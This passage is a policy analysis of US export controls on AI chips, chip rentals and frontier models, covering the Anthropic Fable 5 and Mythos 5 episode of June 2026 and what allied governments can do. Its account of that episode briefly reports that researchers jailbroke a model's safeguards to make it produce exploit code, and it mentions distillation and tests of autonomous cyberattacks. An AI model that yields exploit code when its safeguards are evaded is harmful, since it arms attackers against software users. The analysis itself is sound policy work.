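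The list entry did not change, which is awkward for allies. A government that had copied the 4,800 threshold would still have had the same list as the United States in January 2026, but it would have had to decide whether to start granting licences that Washington had been refusing until then.

### Chips that go to another country first

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can have it delivered to another country. On 17 November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for AI chips going to any company headquartered in China or with its ultimate parent there, even if the company is in, say, Malaysia. The same rule applies to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations).

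This stops a Chinese company from buying through an openly owned foreign subsidiary. It works less well against a shell company with local directors and owners, or against a real local business that resells its chips. The seller has to find out who is behind the order, often from the buyer's documents alone.

The best public evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from trade statistics. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) compared Taiwan's and China's figures on server trade. The server imports China recorded from Taiwan were worth 75 times the exports Taiwan recorded to China. Some of the gap arises because Taiwan records where a shipment goes, while China records where the goods were made. A server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export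 to Malaysia.

The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and they argue that only AI servers cost that much. They put the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The price evidence makes large-scale diversion hard to deny. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, but this figure is harder to check because it depends on their private supply-chain data. The same analysts think more chips reach China by re-export from the United States than by any other route.

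US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

Diversion can also start at the factory. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which is under US restrictions. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Since January 2025 BIS has told chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip, unless its designer has approval or the manufacturer can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule left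 manufacturers fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the allies it left out

The Biden administration responded to diversion by limiting how many chips most countries could have, whoever bought them. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the administration's last week. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world and divided countries into three groups.

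The first group, which could import chips with few restrictions, consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. BIS would refuse licences for a second group, made up of China and the other arms-embargoed countries. All other countries formed a middle group, and each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H200s.

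Some imports into the middle countries did not count towards the cap. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, under a simple exception. A data-centre operator that passed a US security review could get a larger allowance of its own. American cloud companies that passed could build in many countries without separate licences, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle country. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) also lists new controls on the weights of some closed AI models among the main changes.

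A country cap would have made the largest diversion schemes harder, because a middle country could not have imported far more chips than its data centres could use. But smugglers could still have used the exception for small buyers. Ten shell companies, each ordering just under its yearly allowance, could together have imported nearly 17,000 H200s without any counting toward the cap.

The line between the first two groups, which split the EU, caused the most trouble with allies. Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland were in the top group. The other 17 members, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Austria, Czechia and the Baltic states, were in the second. Most of these 17 belong to NATO, and all except Cyprus belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but neither membership had been enough to put them in the group Washington trusted most.

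Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day the rule was announced. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. The rule also posed a legal difficulty for the EU's single market, within which goods move freely, because a German company would have needed a US licence or an exception to send controlled chips to its own data centre in Poland.

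The rule gave countries a reason to align with Washington. The White House said a middle-tier country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, energy and technology security. But this meant Poland had to bargain for part of the access that Germany received automatically, and the offer did little to reduce the complaints.

American chipmakers also disliked the rule. Their trade association, the SIA (2025), told BIS that the country quotas would restrict many mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of how the buyer planned to use them or how many it combined. It also said the rule relied on inaccurate data and could weaken US leadership. The association represents companies that lose sales under such a rule, but its complaint about scope is fair, because a worldwide licence requirement applies to every honest buyer in order to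 find the few who resell.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, so for eighteen months the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contained a worldwide licensing system that BIS had said it would not enforce.

This led exporters to ask whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies abroad had also been dropped, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it into its own worldwide licence requirement. BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that the 2023 requirement still applied. It added that, "until further notice", legitimate data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had. An ally trying to keep its rules in line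 with Washington's would have had the same trouble as the exporters, since the published text no longer showed which parts were in force.

### Renting the chips

All of these rules covered the sale or movement of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in someone else's data centre and use them over the internet. BIS had decided in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power in this way was not an export under its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of the computation, but no chip or controlled technology.

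By 2026, renting chips in data centres abroad was an important source of computing power for Chinese AI companies. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of giant data centres in Malaysia that supplied several of the leading companies. Parekh argues that most of what the newspaper described was a system the US government had chosen. That was right at least in law, because the operators could import the chips and no US rule stopped them from renting them to Chinese tenants.

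BIS changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with ordering and writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Allied officials who usually discuss chip controls with the Commerce Department may therefore also need to talk to other parts of the US government.

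The main provision controls the chips rather than the rental service. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre in any country will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS decides these applications case by case, but a Chinese company that wants to buy H200s for its own site in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. It may therefore have a better chance if a Malaysian operator applies to buy the chips and rents them to it.

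"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H200s or 2,400 A100s if every chip counts at its full rating. The Diffusion Rule's limits were much higher. It let a small buyer in a middle country import more than twice that amount each year without counting it against the cap. A customer with 760 H200s can still do serious work. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which would take about five months on 760 H200s at the same efficiency. The largest training runs now need many times more computing power, though, and would take years on a cluster of this size.

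A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of several places. The rule partly addresses this because, according to Morrison Foerster, the total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as one system. But if the developer rents from unrelated operators whose sites are not linked, each rental may stay below the limit. Splitting the chips up works poorly for one enormous training job, since they have to exchange data constantly. It works better for answering users' questions or running many small experiments, which can be done in separate places.

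The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Under the EAR, a change in who uses an item or what it is used for can count as a "transfer", even if the item stays in the same building. An operator that imported its chips for local customers therefore needs a licence before supplying significant computing power to a Chinese customer. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content does not apply, because the rule sets no minimum share.

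Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future chip purchases, so an operator that expects to buy several more generations from Nvidia has a strong reason to comply, while one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out has less. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of past deployments significant but contestable. The operators could argue that BIS had told them for years that renting out computing power was not an export.

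The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. The exemption protects a large, mostly harmless business, but it is hard to police. A chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and some Chinese companies, such as ByteDance, do both. To apply the exemption, a data-centre operator would need to know what its tenant's programs are doing, and the tenant has commercial reasons to keep that private.

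BIS expects operators, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control. A shell company can evade these checks whether it buys chips or rents them, but renting is easier to disguise. A front company in Singapore that rents chips only has to pass on its login details, whereas one that buys them has to smuggle servers.

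### Five countries and a threat to others

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Thailand and Brazil are major non-NATO allies under US law. None of the five countries belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so they have never agreed to follow its lists.

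Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in these countries without this licence if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. A French or Japanese cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia does not get this exemption. BIS may believe it can supervise American companies more easily, and it probably can, but a European competitor will still see a security rule that lets its American rivals get chips faster.

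BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new controls. The possible consequences include restrictions on imports from the country, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status in the US export control system. BIS could also put the foreign companies and individuals involved on the Entity List, its main list of restricted foreign parties, or temporarily ban exports to them. It has not said how it would distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that fails to notice it. The distinction matters for a country like Malaysia, which began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips in July 2025 but has only a small agency to check compliance.

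Companies and banks reacted before BIS had punished anyone. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in Korea's Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already ordered, and banks suspended loans for related projects. Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. If they sell in a hurry, BIS will have a new resale problem to monitor.

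### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

Congress has been working on a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed a first version in September 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), but it did not become law. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation.

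The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) so that BIS could control remote access itself. The version in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. Access that results from recklessness or negligence would count, a wider standard than that of the November rule, which requires knowledge. BIS could act where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill covers goods, software and technology, not only AI chips.

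It would not by itself stop anyone from renting a chip. BIS would still have to write a rule setting how much computing power needs a licence, and for which customers. That rule would probably keep the 12 million TPP threshold or something like it, and it would probably still be difficult to find out who a customer really is.

The bill would provide a firmer legal basis. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, argued in June that BIS had no authority to require a licence when a foreign company trains a model on controlled chips over the internet. Five months later, the administration partly worked around this problem by regulating the chips that go into the data centre. The legal basis for this approach looks solid for new shipments, because ECRA clearly allows BIS to restrict an export according to its intended use. It looks weaker for chips that an operator lawfully imported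 years ago, where BIS has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware.

The bill would also let BIS deal with data centres in the United States. The November rule does not apply to them because installing a chip in a data centre in Virginia is not an export. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The United States is therefore asking Malaysia and Singapore to keep out Chinese tenants that American data centres may still accept.

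## Controlling AI models and access to them

Unlike an AI chip, which is a physical object with a rating that an exporter can calculate, an AI model is a very large file of numbers. Most foreign customers never receive the file. They send questions over the internet to a data centre, which sends back answers. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop one company from providing this service to foreigners. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether export law allowed it.

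### How export law classifies algorithms, data and models

The Wassenaar lists have no general entry for AI models, so an exporter has to work out whether a model is connected closely enough to a listed item, such as a missile or a radar, to be controlled. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, has examined how the existing tests apply.

Software needs a licence if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technology needs one if it is "required" for the item to reach the performance that put it on the list. Public-domain software and information are generally exempt, as is basic scientific research. A trained model could count as either software or technology. The definition of technical data lists "models" alongside blueprints and formulae. But the word has been in the US regulations since at least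 1996, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so it was not written with today's AI in mind.

Basic learning algorithms rarely meet either test. The same algorithm can train a model to recognise tumours or tanks, so it is not required for any particular weapon. Developers also publish most of these algorithms.

Training data is less clear-cut. Raw photographs do little for a weapon, but developers select, label and package data before they use it, and each step shows more of what they want the model to do. Many arms companies build or commission their own data sets, which makes the purpose easier to prove. Officials can assess the trained model in the same way, by asking what its data and design enable a listed item to do. Governments differ in how strictly they read "specially designed", so a model could need a licence in one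 Wassenaar country but not another.

Suppose an arms company trains a model on labelled infrared images of tanks so that a fire-control system can pick out targets. Fire-control systems are on the Munitions List, and the company made the model only for this use, so the model is specially designed software. The labelled images are probably required technology if the system could not reach its performance without them. The learning algorithm probably needs no licence, because other developers use it to sort personal photos.

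An army could use a general-purpose language model, trained on much of the public internet, to summarise intelligence reports or write code for a fire-control system. But the developer did not design the model for any listed item, and it is hard to call the model "required" for one when several rivals would do the job. If the developer has published it, the public-domain exemption also applies. That leaves the catch-all controls, which according to Brockmann usually cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo, a group that does not include China.

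The tests therefore cover the narrow model but not the general one, even though the general one might be more useful to an army. Brockmann accepts part of this gap because controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. He suggests that governments publish how they interpret the two tests, list some sensitive applications such as facial recognition, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk buyers. Of these, only the extended end-use controls would do much about general-purpose models.

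Enforcement is difficult in either case, as it is for other software. Officials depend on company records and on audits that use digital forensics, and some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

### The first attempt to list model weights

In January 2025, BIS tried to control general-purpose models based on the amount of computation used to train them. As part of the AI Diffusion Rule, it added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a closed model is one whose developer keeps them private. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's knowledge and train away its safeguards.

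A developer would need to run about 30,000 Nvidia H200 chips at 40% of their full speed for just over three months to reach 10^26 operations. Like the limits on chips, this threshold is a quantity engineers can calculate, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's ability. DeepSeek's V3, which came close to the best American models of its time, took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

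The entry exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that the reason is practical, since nobody can contain a model's spread after publication. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because a foreign buyer could download the open one instead. Even so, a company would have needed a licence to move closed weights to a data centre abroad, but not to publish equally powerful weights online.

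The Trump administration stopped enforcing the entry in May 2025, along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. When it restricted Anthropic's models a year later, Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that it was still not enforcing the earlier model controls. Those controls would not have served the administration's purpose, because Anthropic's customers used the models without receiving the weights.

### The letters to Anthropic in June 2026

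Since April, the American AI developer Anthropic had been sharing a model called Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions, because it was unusually good at finding software flaws. By June, about 200 firms had access through Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity requests and passed them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted Glasswing partners.

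Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. He told the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever located, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main passage. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

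The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It also warned that banning every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases, because no developer could yet prevent jailbreaks completely.

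Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested the Amazon technique on other models, and that every one could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from them, but it named the models, so other researchers could check the results. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the Commerce Department handled such assessments.

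On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted filters.

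Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

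### The legal grounds for the order

Lutnick cited two powers. Section 1758 of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies, a power the Commerce Department had never used before, according to an export control expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

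The military intelligence rule fits a concern about hacking tools, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for that concern. But the rule applies to particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner, and the law firm found no precedent for this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. That could explain why officials did not name only China, since a Chinese officer could pose as a citizen of another country. But the officer could also pose as an American, and the order itself left Americans free to use both models.

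The use of section 1758 raised a procedural problem. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the section's process of interagency review and public comment and, if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler later confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that "is informed" letters did not need it. BIS has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those letters dealt with specific buyers, whereas this one covered all foreign nationals (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*).

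### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Neither power helps the government unless Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein considers whether the controlled export could have been the model's weights, its answers or access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best because a person who receives them has the whole technology. But they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would have affected only foreign employees who worked with them directly, possibly including people the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

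A model's answers are a more promising target for export controls. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. A model's answer also plainly reaches the user. However, *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone build. A rule about answers would also not have restricted ordinary uses, such as help with a spreadsheet.

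The remaining option is to control access, but BIS's own past guidance counts against that. Its 2009 and 2014 opinions on rented computing power, and a third opinion from 2011, were still on its website in June 2026, and companies also relied on all three for remote access to software. The deemed export rule does not cover such access either. It applies when a foreigner in the United States receives technology or source code, and a Fable user sees only replies, never the weights, code or design. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having the potential to see technology does not count as receiving it.

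The government's best answer is distillation, in which a rival laboratory puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the replies. This transfers some of the ability without the weights. The argument is that if enough replies can reproduce a model, providing them amounts to giving away the model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distillation. According to one report, which Tech Policy Press describes as resting on a single source, officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it this way.

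The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. With a lot of work, a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, the form a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier to do on a large scale than reverse engineering. But distillation depends on asking a large volume of questions. It could justify limiting heavy users or banning particular laboratories, but it gives little reason to restrict a foreign engineer who asks ten questions a day.

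The critics have the stronger case about access under the rules as they stood. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act five months earlier to give BIS this kind of power, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked it. The government could have used sanctions law, which the Treasury already uses to stop some cloud services to Russia. But that law protects "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

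### The lawsuit and what came after

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its product, and that the order went beyond what ECRA allowed (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also said that every day without the model reduced its chances of survival. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction.

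The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. No judge ruled on whether access is an export, so the Commerce Department can send another such letter, and the next company to receive one will face the same uncertainty.

No general rule had followed by mid-July, when Kessler testified. He said he expected more rules on the release of advanced models and pointed to an executive order of 2 June as the framework for the time being. Under that order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Asked what would happen if a developer did not volunteer, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

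On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its GPT-5.6 model only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. There were about 20 partners, according to the law firm Steptoe, and the list was not public. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) called the result in effect a licensing system, with officials apparently making up the rules as they went along. That seems fair for the summer of 2026, when two leading developers had held back models at the government's demand or request and neither could look up the standard it had to meet.

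An ally that wanted to match the US policy would have had no rule to adopt, because the June letter set no technical threshold and treated the ally's own citizens as the risk. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list, and publish the technical features that concern it. Other developers would then know whether the controls covered their models, and an allied government could judge whether the description made sense. The description would be hard to write, though, because a threshold based on training computation has the weakness that V3 exposed, and one based on hacking ability would need a test that several governments trusted.

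### What allied users lost

Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access to both models without warning. So did customers who used them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic. *Sovereign by necessity*, a University of Surrey study (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), reports that some companies had built Fable 5 into their daily operations and that their work stopped mid-task. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, since the supplier was obeying the law.

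Since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, few customers can have depended on it for long. The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more for security, because its users were trying to find flaws in important software before attackers did. The first exemption restored access only for American organisations. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to expand access to Glasswing's international partners.

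The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, and some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the phrase. He thinks the order may have been a legitimate or disproportionate response to a security concern, but not a deliberate move against Europe. American customers lost the models at the same moment, which supports his view of the intent. But a hospital or ministry planning for an interruption will care less about the motive than about how quickly it could happen.

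Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best AI models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that the government of the country producing the models can revoke it. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to AI with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. They think the same mistrust will lead allies to duplicate American AI.

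Few allies could train their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single large training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and put the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. European projects would still need imported chips, which are also under US controls. A country could, however, run open-weight or licensed models on its own computers for sensitive work, at a cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this, along with negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional projects and better basic security. They see the danger as mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched systems.

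Allies would value a guarantee of access to US models most, and Washington could most easily attach conditions to it. The United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for an AI partnership. The United States could ask other governments to match its chip controls in exchange for reliable access to its models. After June 2026, those governments would question how reliable such a promise was, because Lutnick's order at first made no exception for allies.

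### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop powerful software from leaving the country. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, because adversaries could use it to hide their communications. American companies often sold a weakened version abroad. But the mathematics was in academic journals, and programmers everywhere could write their own encryption software. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its source code as a book, which they could lawfully export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. Industry lobbied against the rules, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000.

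In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, concludes from encryption and several other technologies that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop substitutes. The substitutes may be worse at first, but they are better than nothing. He also thinks that overly loose controls let dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and he sees no clear way out of the dilemma.

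How well the precedent fits depends on whether the developer has published the model:

| | Encryption software | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a foreign user has | The program | The weights | An account |
| What the user needs to run it | An ordinary computer | AI chips, for the largest models | An internet connection |
| Whether the supplier can cut off existing users | No | No, if they run their own copy | Yes, within hours |

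A closed model is easier to control than encryption software. The shutdown of 12 June worked almost at once, whereas no official in the 1990s could have disabled the copies of PGP already in Europe. Training a rival to Mythos 5 also takes far more money and equipment than writing an encryption program.

Open-weight models are much closer to the precedent. Users can copy the weights at almost no cost and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a released model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights. British and American government testers found that it completed a whole attack on a simulated company network on its own once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. On a harder test involving 41 recent flaws in a web browser's software, the best closed models gained full control in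 about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got weaker results from them.

In July 2026, a control on the best closed models could still keep some abilities from a foreign attacker, though the attacker had a usable substitute for others. How long such a gap lasts is uncertain, because it narrows whenever a laboratory publishes a better model, and the US government can't stop a Chinese laboratory from doing so. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading at all. The July tests suggest that this is overstated and that controls can at least delay the spread of the most dangerous skills.

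The comparison with encryption is limited because large AI models need so much hardware to run. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, so a user would need at least ten H200 chips just to hold it in memory. Serving thousands of people or running many attacks at once would take many more. Chip controls therefore still limit what a buyer can do with a model that anyone can download, though less so for small models, which need fewer chips.

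Open-weight models are the obvious way for allies to protect themselves against another shutdown. CEPA, a Washington research group, reported that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers, and China offered cheap open models. A security policy that drives allied companies to Chinese models is awkward for the US government, which was reportedly considering restrictions on access to those models in July 2026. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others responded by publicly supporting open models, arguing that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'.

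This insurance is limited because China could keep its next generation of models private, and the United States could make it harder for companies to use Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights, and the computers to run them, instead of relying on a download site to stay open. No foreign government can switch off a stored copy, though it will fall behind newer models.

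## What allied governments are able and willing to do

Before asking an ally to match a control, US officials need to know whether the ally's law permits it and what the country would lose by agreeing. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a CSIS survey of the main allied suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment, found that these countries had much narrower powers than the United States. But all of them could already put AI chips and chipmaking machines on their control lists without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement, so an ally that lacks a control has often chosen not to adopt it.

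### What each government's law allows

The table gives the position in late 2026. Several entries have changed since Allen and Goldston published their survey in March 2025.

| | Can it list items outside the regimes? | Control by end use | Control by end user | Limits on its own nationals' services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Since 2025, where member states have agreed | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
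| Netherlands | Yes; chip equipment since 2023 | EU rules | Only through EU sanctions | EU rules |
| Germany | Yes; chip equipment since 2024 | EU rules | Only through EU sanctions | EU rules |
| Japan | Yes; chip equipment since 2023 | Weapons of mass destruction; conventional weapons, more broadly since October 2025 | List of 835 organisations that exporters must check | Weapons of mass destruction |
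| South Korea | Since 2024, where other countries control the item | Weapons of mass destruction | Parties under UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Taiwan | Yes; 18 more items since February 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction | 10,844 listed parties, including Huawei and SMIC | None in export law, but other laws restrict chip engineers |

None of the six has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so a company can avoid an allied control by making the goods in another country. In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese firms responded by moving production to their Korean subsidiaries, which was legal. Makers of simpler parts might also move production, though a maker of lithography machines could not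 do so as easily.

Japan has since rewritten its catch-all controls. For most destinations, companies exporting unlisted goods that might be used for conventional weapons used to need a licence only if the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) notified them. The ministry changed this after Japanese machine tools and electronic parts turned up in weapons production following Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025). Since October 2025, companies exporting certain goods, including machine tools, integrated circuits and inspection equipment, have had to check for themselves who will use the goods and for what purpose. METI can also require a licence for unlisted goods going to 27 trusted countries, including the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, if it suspects they will be diverted.

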